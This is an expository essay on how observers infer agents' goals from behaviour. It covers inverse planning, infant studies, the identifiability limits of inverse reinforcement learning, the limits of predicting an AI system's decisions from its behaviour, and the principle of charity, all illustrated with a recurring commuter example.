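A model that uses only β treats every mistake as a random slip. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* that people also plan badly and muddle their goals. An observer might call it a slip if someone takes one step out of the house and turns back for her keys, but if she walks all the way to the bus stop before turning back, she probably failed to plan.

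In this model, the agent plans only a limited number of steps ahead, occasionally does something it didn't intend, and occasionally pursues a garbled version of its goal. Observers use the model in reverse to infer the goal from the agent's actions, as in ordinary inverse planning.

In the first experiment, people watched an agent in a maze try to collect one of three gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one animation, the agent used a key on the first door to the red gem without collecting two other keys, and got stuck at a second door. Observers identified the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the agent would never reach it. At that point, a model that allowed only for random slips raised its probability for the yellow gem, because the agent could still reach that gem without a key.

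In the second experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it spelled "paer", observers inferred that it was trying to spell "pear". The model with random slips rated words such as "reap" more likely, which took fewer moves to reach from "paer".

Across 16 animations in each experiment, the full model's probabilities correlated at 0.87 with the average judgements of 18 people in the maze task, and at 0.86 with those of 27 people in the spelling task. Alanqary and colleagues chose the model's settings to maximise these correlations, but the model also did well with most other settings. Simpler models fitted slightly better when an agent made only a slip and corrected itself.

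Observers often understood the agent's goal but could not explain its mistake. When asked whether the agent had made a mistake, 81% noticed it in the maze task and 70% in the spelling task, but observers correctly identified slips in single actions only 20% of the time.

Ben can also explain Ana's walk as a mistake. She may want to be at work and have read the notice, but have set off thinking about a meeting. By the earlier figures, someone in that state has a 59% chance of walking to the station. If Ben gives this lapse a prior chance of 10% and keeps the 20% chance that she hasn't read the notice, the probability of the café explanation falls further, from 45% to 36%. The probability of the lapse is then 20%, and the probability that she hasn't read the notice is 41%.

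### Which beliefs people mention

If another neighbour asks Ben why Ana is walking to the station, he won't list everything he thinks she believes. He might say, "She thinks the 8:05 is running," but probably not, "She believes the station is at the end of that road," though he is more certain of the second. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (Ying, Hillel and colleagues, 2025) investigated how people choose which beliefs to mention.

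In one study, 41 people watched animations of a player in a maze who had to find keys inside boxes and unlock doors to reach a treasure chest. After each animation, they ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to use each one. The researchers compared the average rankings with three measures. Accuracy is how probable the statement is, given what the observer has seen. Informativity is how much the statement would tell a listener who can see the maze but hasn't drawn any conclusions from the player's movements. Causal relevance depends on whether the player would have acted differently without the belief, and whether she would have acted as she did with it.

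Causal relevance predicted the rankings best, with a correlation of 0.81. Accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.36 and informativity alone 0.43, while the two together reached 0.68. For example, if the player walks to box 1, "she thinks there is a blue key in box 1" explains her movement, but "she believes box 2 is empty" explains very little, even if it is almost certainly true.

People may still care whether the beliefs they attribute are true. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose statements that were all plausible, so accuracy could explain less of the results. The scenarios also don't separate the measures well, since the predictions from causal relevance were closely correlated with those from accuracy and informativity combined. The participants also knew the player's goal from the start, whereas Ben's neighbour doesn't know Ana's goal, so he would learn from "she thinks the 8:05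 is running" what she wants as well as what she believes.

### Where the candidate goals come from

Before the calculation, Ben had narrowed Ana's possible goals to work and the café and judged work nine times as likely. He based this partly on her role and the setting. Van-Horenbeke and Peer (2021), in *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, a review of methods for machines, note that it helps to know where an action takes place and who is doing it, such as a child or a firefighter. A firefighter who breaks a window is probably trying to get someone out. In Ana's case, the day of the week matters. If she has every other Friday off and Ben can't remember which Friday this is, he should give the café a prior of 0.5. Her walk then makes the café 88% probable, even with the 20% chance that she hasn't read the notice.

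He could also ask her. A statement of intention is very useful evidence when the speaker wants the observer to understand, but Van-Horenbeke and Peer point out that some agents try to mislead observers. The statement's value as evidence depends on how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing with a different goal. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, studied judgements about a game show on which two players each secretly choose to split or steal a pot of, say, $100,000. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The players talk first, and both may promise to split. If players who mean to steal make this promise as readily as players who mean to split, it doesn't help an observer predict what they will do.

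The game also shows why an observer should consider more than the obvious goal. A player who cared only about money would always steal, but players on the real show have split about half the time. Houlihan and colleagues found that observers think players care about fairness and their reputation as well as money. After seeing a single choice, observers revise their view of both what the player wants and what she expected the other player to do. The study tested whether a model could match the observers' judgements, but did not test whether those judgements were accurate.

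Observers usually start by assuming that a machine or organisation has the goal it was made to serve. Someone who sees a robot mower turn round at the edge of a lawn will assume that its goal is to cut the grass, without considering that it might be to protect the flowers. This assumption is sensible but can be wrong, because a machine may not do what its designer intended.

The observer's own wishes can also affect the list. If Ben loves the café, he may think of it sooner than he should when he sees someone heading that way. If he hopes Ana has time to talk this morning, he may overestimate the chance that she has the day off. Bayes' rule won't correct either error by itself, because it starts from whatever priors he gives it. Further observations of Ana can correct both errors, as long as her true goal is on his list.

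### What infants take into account

In 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward published the best-known experiment on how infants attribute goals. Infants watched an actor repeatedly reach for one of two toys. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the actor reached to the same place for the other toy than when she reached to the new place for the same toy, which suggests that they had taken the toy rather than the place as her goal. Five-month-olds showed a weaker version of the effect. Nine-month-olds did not show the effect when they had watched an arm-sized inanimate object, rather than an actor, touch the toy.

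*Flexible Goal Attribution in Early Mindreading* (Michael and Christensen, 2016) reviews evidence that the infants had not simply learned to associate the actor with one toy. In one study, five-month-olds watched a self-propelled box approach a cone. If a cylinder had also been there, they later expected the box to choose the cone again. If the cone had been alone, they had no expectation, though they had just as much opportunity to associate it with the box. Inverse planning makes the same distinction. An agent would approach the only object in sight whether it preferred cones or cylinders, so its action provides little evidence of which it prefers.

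Infants also connect the preference with a particular person. After watching one person choose a toy, nine- and twelve-month-olds had no expectation about which toy a second person would choose. Older infants can infer the purpose of an action. When an actor pulled a cloth with a toy on it, twelve-month-olds treated the toy as her goal, but not when the toy lay beside the cloth, where pulling couldn't bring it closer. Woo (2023) notes in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals* that younger infants don't yet make such inferences, for example when someone opens a box to get a toy. Twelve-month-olds even seem to use categories when they infer goals. In *Will any doll do?* (Spaepen and Spelke, 2007), they saw someone choose a red female doll over a blue truck, and then expected her to choose a blue male doll over a red truck.

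Michael and Christensen argue from these findings against a theory by the psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill. On this theory, people have two systems for understanding minds. One is slow, develops over several years, and is flexible enough to draw on anything the observer knows. The other is fast and works from a few fixed principles. It tracks where an agent last came across an object, without representing beliefs as such, and is meant to explain why infants seem to pass some false-belief tests. It identifies an action's goal from the action's function, which in the simplest case is whatever actions of that type have brought about before.

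The objection is that one type of action can have many goals. Someone who reaches for a tap probably wants to turn it on if the water is off, and to turn it off if the water is running. Someone who picks up a toy car may want to play with it or tidy it away. To choose between such goals, infants would have to use what they know about the situation and the person, but the fast system Apperly and Butterfill proposed is meant to work without such knowledge. The tests of false belief raise the same problem. If Sally comes back into a room where someone has moved her doll, an infant can't predict which box she will go to without first assuming that she wants to get the doll.

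Michael and Christensen see two ways to fix the theory. One is to add special rules for goals, which they think would become complicated and arbitrary. The other is to give up the idea that infants rely on a separate, largely closed system.

Butterfill and Apperly (2016), in *Is Goal Ascription Possible in Minimal Mindreading?*, reject this choice. They suggest that an observer's own motor system could identify some goals. When people watch an action, their brains do some of the same planning as when they perform it, which produces expectations about what the hand will do next. If those expectations are wrong, the observer stops attributing that goal to the agent. They also propose a simple rule for preferences. Each time an agent pursues one outcome when it could have pursued another, the observer raises the probability that it will pursue the first one again. This rule would explain Woodward's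 result without any reasoning about desires.

Butterfill and Apperly also say that a fast system can work together with other abilities. Infants can track up to three objects, and as they grow they use this ability to decide which of two boxes to crawl to for food, but the limit of three stays the same. Butterfill and Apperly expect the fast system for minds to keep its limits too. For instance, the eye movements of three-year-olds and adults seem to take account of an agent's false belief about whether an object exists, but not of a false belief about which object it is.

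The preference rule answers part of the objection, but it relies on the observer knowing what the agent could have done instead. Butterfill and Apperly suggest that infants learn this from past experience or from their own motor systems, but the reply doesn't explain how either would apply to the toy beside the cloth. They also allow that one- and two-year-olds may sometimes use a flexible system for goals but still lack one for beliefs. This makes the theory easier to reconcile with the infant studies, which also makes it harder to use those studies to refute it.

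The motor proposal is easier to test, because it implies that observers should have trouble with actions they can't perform. As predicted, three-month-olds, who can't yet pick up objects without help, look equally at both reaches in Woodward's test. However, *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) reports that infants can infer the goals of reaches without first-hand experience of reaching. If so, the motor system can't be the only way infants identify goals.

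Liu (2021) considers it an open question whether infants have a single theory that combines what people want, see and cause. But infants take into account what an agent could see when she chose an object, which suggests that they combine at least what people want and what they see.

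## Why behaviour alone does not settle what the agent wants

When Ben used inverse planning to infer Ana's goal from her walk, he considered only two possible goals and had a fair idea of what she might know. Without such assumptions, the same behaviour fits many different goals, and watching an agent for longer doesn't always narrow them down.

### Trading beliefs against desires

Cara and Dan both take an umbrella when they leave home. Cara thinks it probably won't rain, but she hates getting wet. Dan thinks it probably will rain and doesn't much mind getting wet, but he hates carrying an umbrella on a dry day.

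| | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain, in their view | 20% | 80% |
| Gain from having the umbrella in rain | 8 | 2 |
| Loss from carrying it on a dry day | 1 | 4 |
| Expected net gain | 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 |

The umbrella is worth the same to both of them, so nobody could tell from this choice which of them hates the rain. More choices of the same kind may not help either. The expected utility of an action a is Σ p(s)·u(a,s), where s runs over the possible states of the world (here, rain and dry), p(s) is how probable the agent thinks each state is, and u(a,s) is what the action is worth to the agent in that state. If we replace p with other probabilities, q, and replace u with p·u/q, the q's cancel, so every action keeps its expected utility and the agent makes the same choices. This works for any q that isn't zero in a state the agent thinks possible.

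Dan's numbers come from Cara's in this way, since 8 × 0.2/0.8 = 2 and 1 × 0.8/0.2 = 4. If we did the same for raincoats, taxis and picnics, Dan would match Cara in those choices too. The choice formula with β can't separate them, because it depends only on expected utilities.

Suppose Cara and Dan both hear and believe a forecast that rain is 50% likely. The umbrella is now worth 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 to Cara, who takes it. It is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = −1 to Dan, who leaves it at home.

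The forecast separates Cara and Dan because it gives them the same belief, but other news might not separate them. If they both see a kind of dark cloud that is four times as common on wet days as on dry ones, Cara's probability of rain rises to 50% and Dan's to 94%, and both take their umbrellas. If they see a clear sky that is four times as common on dry days, Cara's falls to 6% and Dan's to 50%, and both leave their umbrellas at home. As long as they update by Bayes' rule and agree on what the evidence indicates, the same option is always better for both.

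Ben might try to measure Cara's belief by offering her a choice between £10 if it rains and £10 if it stays dry. She chooses the money for a dry day, which suggests she doesn't expect rain. But she would make the same choice if she thought rain was 80% likely and £10 was worth sixteen times as much to her on a dry day as on a wet one. Ben will dismiss this as absurd, and he is probably right, but he is relying on what he thinks people want, not on anything Cara has done.

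### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Computer scientists study a similar problem under the name inverse reinforcement learning. They use a reward function to describe what an agent wants. The function gives a number to each step the agent might take, and a discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 one step from now counts as 9.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy at least as good as any other. They assumed that the observer knows how the environment works, that the agent acts perfectly, and that the reward depends only on the agent's current state. Under these assumptions, a reward function fits if the agent could never do better by departing from its policy for one step and then returning to it. A reward of zero everywhere passes this test because all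 policies are then equally good. The sum of any two reward functions that pass the test also passes.

Ng and Russell therefore needed further rules to choose among the reward functions that fit. One was to prefer a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that they also added a penalty that favours rewards of zero in most states. These rules are reasonable, but they don't come from the agent's behaviour.

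*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the analysis to agents that make mistakes, and to rewards that also depend on the action and the state it leads to. It identifies two ways to change an agent's rewards without changing its behaviour.

One way to change what an agent wants without changing its behaviour is to add a gain that it always loses again later. Suppose Ana gains 9 on reaching the bus stop and loses 10 on leaving it, which she has to do one step later. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the loss counts as 9 when she arrives, so it cancels the gain and she behaves exactly like someone who doesn't care about bus stops.

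The other way to change an agent's rewards without changing its behaviour is to move rewards between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. If the bus is on time nine days in ten, and Ana gets a reward of 10 for being on time and 0 for being late, catching it is worth 9 to her on average. The average would also be 9 if she got 0 for being on time and 90 for being late, so catching the bus doesn't show whether she wants to be on time or late.

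Skalse and Abate prove that if an agent follows the choice formula, with each action's long-run value in place of its expected utility, these are the only two changes its behaviour can't reveal. Neither affects how the agent would rank its possible policies in that environment, so an observer with the right decision rule and enough data can recover the whole ranking. A perfect agent's behaviour shows which policies are best, but normally not how it ranks the others, because it never chooses them. If an agent sometimes makes mistakes, an observer can work out how much worse it considers each alternative from how often it chooses that alternative.

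This good news applies only in the environment where the observer watched the agent. If the bus starts running late every other day, catching it is worth 5 to the punctual Ana and 45 to the Ana who hopes for a delay. Skalse and Abate measure such differences on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions score about 0.5. They prove that two reward functions that fitted the same behaviour can score 1 after any change in the environment's probabilities. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions don't affect what happens next.

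Even a tiny change in γ can have this effect, because the rewards that cancel can be any size. If Ana gains 9,000 on reaching the bus stop and loses 10,000 on leaving it, the two still cancel when γ is 0.9. If γ rises to 0.91, going through the bus stop gives her a net loss of 100, and she will avoid it even if being at work is worth 10 to her.

### Mistakes about how the agent decides

An observer never has exactly the right decision rule, so Skalse and Abate also asked which errors are tolerable. If he assumes the choice formula and is wrong only about β, he still ranks the policies correctly. If he is wrong about the shape of the rule, he will still identify the best policy as long as the agent takes every action with some probability and takes the best one most often, but he may rank the other policies wrongly.

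People don't always meet this condition. At her front door, thinking about a meeting, Ana had a 59% chance of walking to the station for a train that wasn't running. An observer who saw many such mornings and used the choice formula would conclude that she preferred the station to the bus. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who assumes an agent acts perfectly has no margin for error about its decision rule.

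Errors about the discount factor or the environment are more serious. Suppose two agents behave identically but want opposite things, judged by the discount factor the observer has assumed. He has to infer the same reward function for both, so if their true reward functions are at a distance of 1, his answer must be at least 0.5 away from one of them. Skalse and Abate show that such pairs exist however small his error about the discount factor is. The same problem arises in the simpler umbrella example, where Ben will attribute Dan's desires to Cara if he wrongly thinks that she considers rain 80% likely.

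Small errors in the observed behaviour can matter too. If Ana very slightly prefers the bus, she will take it on just over half of her mornings, and after a few untypical weeks Ben could easily conclude that she prefers to walk. Skalse and Abate prove that no decision rule in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward can rule out this kind of reversal. They add that their proof concerns agents with rewards very close to zero, which may be rare. But their earlier paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), proves a version that covers rewards of any fixed size. Large rewards can cancel, as they do at the bus stop, and leave the agent nearly indifferent.

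All these results are about guarantees, and a single pair of reward functions that the observer confuses is enough to break one, even if he would be nearly right about most agents. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the reward functions he considers, for example to simple ones, may help, provided the true one is among them.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also find that small biases chosen to do the most damage can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they identify assumptions under which this error grows at most in proportion to the error in the decision rule, so a better account of human behaviour would give a better account of what people want. Skalse and Abate object that one of these assumptions, that a single reward function fits the data best, is rarely true,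 and that another, a technical condition, may not hold in ordinary cases. They also object to measuring error by the numerical difference between two reward functions, because functions with very similar numbers can rank policies in opposite orders. For example, if Ana's rewards are close to zero, Ben can get her preference backwards while making a very small numerical error.

### What an observer can rule out in a new environment

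Someone who knows exactly what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation without knowing what it believes will happen there. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can still predict.

Bellot and colleagues consider an AI system that makes decisions to maximise an outcome, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. An observer can see the system's decisions, the information it had and the results, including that outcome, but not its world model, the set of causes and effects that guides its decisions. The researchers assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer has watched it. They don't assume anything about how the system works inside.

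The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Its patients fall into five equally common types, two of which naturally have a certain blood pressure.

| Patient type | Has this blood pressure naturally | Recovers on A | Recovers on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | no | no |

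Treatment B cures 60% of these patients and A cures 40%, so the AI prescribes B. Now suppose it treats patients who are also taking a second drug, which gives everyone this level of blood pressure. The second drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, so the observer knows that B will cure both types and A will cure only type 4. He has never seen types 2, 3 and 5 with this blood pressure, so the AI may believe anything about them.

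If the AI believes that A would cure all three of these types and B none of them, it will expect A to cure 80% of patients and B 40%. If it believes the opposite, it will expect A to cure 20% and B 100%. The AI's estimate of B's advantage could therefore be anything from −40 to +80 percentage points, so it could prefer either treatment even though the observer knows its goal and has complete data on its past behaviour.

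The general result uses the same worst-case reasoning. Let z be the value that the new situation imposes, such as the blood pressure level. When the outcome is simply success or failure and the agent has no other information about the case, the observer can rule out a decision d* if and only if there is another decision d for which

P_d(z, success) + P_d*(z, failure) > 1

In the original environment, P_d(z, success) is the probability that z occurs naturally and d succeeds, and P_d*(z, failure) is the probability that z occurs naturally and d* fails. In the example, the sum for ruling out A is only 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If z occurred naturally in the original environment less than half the time under both decisions, the observer can't rule out either. If instead 90% of patients had this blood pressure naturally, and B cured all of them and A only half, the sum would be 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35, and the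 observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A.

If the agent also has some information c about the case, such as the patient's age, the observer needs three numbers for each decision: k, the probability that c and z occur together; m, the probability that z doesn't occur; and y, the average outcome when c and z occur together. The worst and best results the agent could expect from the decision are then

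worst = k·y / (k + m), best = (k·y + m) / (k + m)

The observer can rule out d* if and only if the worst result for some other decision d is better than the best result for d*. The gap between the worst and best results comes from m, the share of cases that lacked z before, because the observer knows nothing about how those cases would turn out with z.

The observer can do better if he has seen the agent in several environments, especially in experiments that fixed some of the relevant variables, because he can use whichever combination of environments gives the tightest bound. It also helps to know something about causes, for instance that another variable he has measured accounts for any misleading link between blood pressure and recovery. The agent's competence at other goals may help too, since Richens and colleagues showed that it reveals the probabilities in the agent's environment.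 But those probabilities describe the old environment and may not show what the second drug would do.

Weaker assumptions give looser bounds. If the AI's predictions may be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the difference between probabilities, the lowest possible advantage for B falls from −40 to −55 points. If the AI ignores small differences between treatments, the observer can rule out only differences large enough for the AI to act on.

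Behaviour doesn't help at all if the agent learns that the causes of some variable have changed, but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer then can't rule out any decision. The observer can do a little better if he knows how common each value of the variable is in the new environment. For example, when the AI moves to older patients, 90% of whom have the blood pressure level in question, B's advantage must be at least −55 points, though A's could still be as low as −100.

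The observer also has to be right about the goal. Suppose the AI is maximising its own idea of health rather than the measured recovery he can see. If he knows nothing about how the two are related, he can't predict anything about the new situation. If he knows that the AI counts at least 90% of the measured recoveries as healthy, he can prove that B's advantage is at least −64 points, which is a weaker bound than the −40 he could prove when he knew the goal.

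### Why simplicity does not settle it

Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent pursues its goal competently. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about a human without that assumption. They model the human as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the human's biases. They also assume the observer already knows exactly what the human would do in every state, so watching the human would reveal nothing more.

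An observer can't infer Ana's reward function from her behaviour alone. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is. Ana may be rational and want to be at work by nine, or she may want to be late and always do the opposite of what would make her late.

The obvious reply is that the observer should choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann test this by measuring the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd explanations of Ana's behaviour turn out to be among the simplest:

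- She wants nothing, and her planner just produces these movements.
- She wants to make each of these movements for its own sake, and she always does what she wants.
- She wants to avoid each of these movements, and she always does what she least wants.

Any explanation that fits her behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it. These three contain little more than that, so no other explanation can be much simpler. This result assumes a programming language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing the sign of a reward, can be written as short programs.

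An observer who chooses the simplest explanation needs to know whether the sensible one is more complex than these. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, but they can't prove it. They argue that a sensible explanation has to specify each of Ana's biases and how strong it is. In one study, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so the explanation has to specify that too, and behaviour alone doesn't determine it.

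If the conjecture is false, simplicity might not favour the three absurd explanations over the sensible one, but it still wouldn't settle what Ana wants. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little to a program, so a rational Ana who wants to be punctual is about as simple an explanation as a perverse Ana who wants to be late.

Someone who knows what Ana would do in every state can predict her without knowing what she wants. But anyone who wants to help her needs to know what she wants, because helping the perverse Ana would mean making her late. Ben needs to know too, because he has seen only some of what she does. If he thinks she wants particular movements for their own sake, he can't work out what she will do on a morning unlike any he has seen.

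Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people do judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree in their judgments. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody can learn these assumptions from observation alone.

### Charity

Philosophers had already proposed assumptions of this kind. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who has to understand a stranger without knowing the stranger's language or beliefs. Whether the stranger accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what he believes, just as taking an umbrella depends on both belief and desire. Davidson proposed a principle of charity, under which the interpreter should assume that the stranger is right about most things, by the interpreter's own standards, and work out the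 meanings from there. Davidson later extended this method to desires.

David Lewis published a paper with the same title in 1974. His interpreter knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. One of Lewis's principles is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another is that they should be roughly the ones we would have if we had had his evidence and upbringing. Both accounts of why Cara takes her umbrella satisfy the first principle, so we need the second to choose between them. If she has seen a forecast giving a 20% chance of rain, we should assume she believes it and conclude that she hates getting wet.

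Lewis's version of charity is safer than simply assuming that other people are right, because Ben would have to ask whether Ana had seen the cancellation notice before concluding that she knew what it said. Davidson also allowed for mistakes that the interpreter can explain, so in practice his version often leads to the same interpretation.

Charity also rules out goals that fit everything an agent does but would be strange things to want. In a later paper, "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), Lewis gives the example of someone who seems to want a long life. We could say she wants a long life unless she was born on a Monday, in which case she wants a life that lasts an even number of weeks. If she was born on a Tuesday and knows it, everything she does will fit this desire as well as the ordinary one, but we still attribute the ordinary one to her.

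Davidson and Lewis disagreed about how much ambiguity would remain. Davidson accepted that several interpretations might fit equally well, and compared them to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Lewis thought that if two very different interpretations of the same person perfectly satisfied every known principle, we had not yet found all the principles.

Davidson's comparison works for some cases in this section. As long as the bus is late one day in ten, the punctual Ana and the Ana who hopes for a delay are like two temperature scales, because the same predictions hold for both. The comparison doesn't work for Cara and Dan, who act differently when they hear a forecast of 50%. Lewis's reply is hard to refute, because he can always answer a new ambiguity by adding another principle. But a principle about what people ought to want is not a further observation of Karl. If Karl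 really has a strange desire, we will attribute the wrong desire to him by interpreting him charitably.

The observer therefore uses charity to choose among the interpretations that fit the behaviour. Most people who carry umbrellas want to stay dry, which is a good reason to expect the same of Cara, but he needed charity to infer what most people want from what they do and say. His standards for interpreting people may also be specific to his culture. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

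An observer who sees Dan take his umbrella will probably assume that Dan hates getting wet. The observer's predictions will be correct every morning that Dan thinks rain is very likely, so the observer will have no reason to doubt this assumption until the forecast is 50% and Dan leaves his umbrella at home.

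## What goes wrong when the attributed goal is wrong

Attributing the wrong goal to an agent, or leaving out a goal it has, doesn't always lead to a wrong prediction, as Dan's umbrella shows. Even when the prediction is wrong, the observer can often keep attributing the same goal by revising another assumption, such as what the agent knows, how well it reasons or what it has.

### Right for the wrong reason

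Suppose engineering work closes the railway for four weeks, and Ana takes the bus to work on all twenty working days. She wants to be at work by nine, but she also enjoys the view from the top deck, which makes the bus worth 11 to her instead of 8. Ben assumes that she only wants to be at work by nine. With β at 0.5, she has a 99% chance of taking the bus each morning, compared with 97% if she didn't care about the view. Ben predicts that she will take the bus every day, and he is right all twenty times.

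By the end of the month, Ben will probably feel that he knows what Ana wants. But an observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more probable under that explanation, and each bus ride is only 1.02 times as probable if she likes the view as if she doesn't. If Ben started out thinking the two were equally likely, twenty rides should raise his probability that she likes the view to only about 60%. If two goals made the bus equally probable, no number of rides would help him choose between them.

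When the trains start running again, she has a 73% chance of taking the bus if she likes the view and a 37% chance if she doesn't. If she takes the bus that morning, Ben learns as much about whether she likes the view as he would from about thirty rides during the closure.

The twenty rides make it very unlikely that Ana wanted to stay at home or go to the station café on those days. But they all happened in the same situation, so they do little to show him which of the goals that call for a bus in that situation she had. Many goals can be pursued by the same means. Someone may correctly predict every week that a colleague will volunteer for overtime without knowing whether she is saving for a house or avoiding an unhappy home.

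Sometimes this is good enough. If Ben only wants to know whether to save Ana a seat during the closure, it doesn't matter that he is wrong about the view.

### When the goals call for different actions

Ben's mistake starts to matter when the trains return and he waits for Ana on the platform. He couldn't have noticed it from his twenty correct predictions, because none of them depended on whether she liked the view.

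Saddam Hussein seems to have made a far more serious mistake of this kind about the United States. The evidence comes from *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) by the Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq for prohibited weapons and questioned captured officials after the American-led invasion of 2003. The group's findings are usually known as the Duelfer report, after the weapons inspector Charles Duelfer.

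According to these officials, Saddam believed the United States had already achieved its aims in the Gulf by establishing a military presence there, and that it feared casualties too much to invade Iraq. His director of military intelligence recalled a meeting two or three months before the war at which Saddam asked 150 officers why the Americans would come when they needed nothing from Iraq. He thought any attack would resemble Desert Fox, the air strikes of December 1998.

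Someone with this view of American aims would have expected sanctions and occasional air strikes during the 1990s, and would have been right. But American leaders might have done the same things if they wanted to remove Saddam and had not yet decided that an invasion was worth it. An observer could clearly tell these aims apart only when the leaders had to choose whether to invade, and by then it was too late for Saddam to act on the difference.

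Saddam Hussein's view of American aims may once have been accurate and then gone out of date. The Iraq Survey Group thinks he failed to see how much American attitudes changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He may also have misjudged how much the Americans minded casualties, which is a different mistake from misjudging their goal.

### Keeping the goal and blaming the agent

On her day off, Ana has read the cancellation notice and is walking to the station café. This time, suppose Ben has never thought of the café. The only goal he considers is getting to work, but he still allows a 20% chance that she hasn't read the notice. Inverse planning then gives him the following:

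| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of walking to the station | Product | Probability after seeing her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants work, does not know | 20% | 61.8% | 12.4% | 93% |
| Wants work, knows | 80% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 7% |

Ben is now 93% sure that Ana doesn't know about the cancellation. His arithmetic is correct, but the table doesn't include the true explanation.

He runs after Ana and tells her the 8:05 isn't running. If she wants to get to work, there is now a 97% chance that she will turn back for the bus. She thanks him and walks on.

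Ben could decide she doesn't believe him, but she would have to be more than 90% sure the train was running to prefer the station to the bus. She might also have set off without using what she knew, as people sometimes do, but he has just reminded her.

Ben may therefore conclude that Ana is behaving erratically, and the choice formula supports that conclusion. If she wants to get to work and knows about the cancellation, walking on is the worst of her three options. The formula gives the worst option its highest probability, one third, when β is zero, which means she is choosing at random. As long as Ben considers no other goal, his best explanation for her walk is that she doesn't care where she goes, even though the walk is sensible given her actual goal.

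Concluding that Ana chooses at random also makes Ben's original mistake about her goal harder to find. He will then consider all her actions equally likely whatever she wants, so nothing she does can show him that he is wrong. He also can't predict whether she will take the bus tomorrow.

Ben could have protected himself without thinking of the café. Suppose he gives "some other goal" a prior of 10%. He doesn't know what this goal might be, so he treats all three actions as equally likely under it.

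| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of walking to the station | Product | Probability after seeing her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants work, does not know | 18% | 61.8% | 11.1% | 73% |
| Wants work, knows | 72% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 5% |
| Some other goal | 10% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 22% |

If she has some other goal, there is still a 20% chance that she hasn't read the notice. Ben therefore adds a fifth of the 22% to the 73%, which makes him 77% sure that she doesn't know, down from 93%. He should still tell her, but now expect an 83% chance that she turns back and an 8% chance that she walks on. When she walks on, the probability of "some other goal" rises to 90%. He still doesn't know what she wants, but he can stop trying to get her onto the bus.

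Giving another goal a nonzero prior matters more than the prior's exact size. Even a prior of 1% would rise to 44% after she walked on, whereas a prior of zero would stay at zero. Ben could base the figure on how often he has been wrong about people's goals in similar situations.

### Which assumption people give up

When Ana walks on, Ben has to give up at least one of his assumptions. Dennett and Stich disagreed about how soon observers start to doubt the agent's rationality.

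In the experiments by Alanqary and colleagues, observers tended to keep the goal they had attributed to the agent and allow that it might have made a mistake. When the agent that had spelled "paer" corrected itself, they remained confident that it had been trying to spell "pear".

But these observers saw the possible goals in advance, and the true one was always among them. They earned points for giving it a high probability. Three of the four sets of animations in each experiment contained mistakes, so the observers had good reason to expect mistakes. Alanqary and colleagues deliberately didn't address how people come up with possible goals. Their results therefore don't show what Ben would do if he had never considered the café.

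Gershman and colleagues asked people a more open question, which was why an agent kept to its old route. About half said it was out of habit. But all the participants already knew that the agent was going home, so they had little reason to attribute a different goal to it.

Both experiments suggest that people will attribute a mistake or a habit to an agent when they are sure of its goal. The experiments don't show which assumption people give up first when equally unsure of the agent's goal, knowledge and reasoning. Bayes' rule doesn't fix the order. In Ben's second table, he first suspects that Ana doesn't know about the cancellation, because he gave this a higher prior than another goal and because her walk was more probable if she didn't know. Once he has told her, another goal becomes the better explanation.

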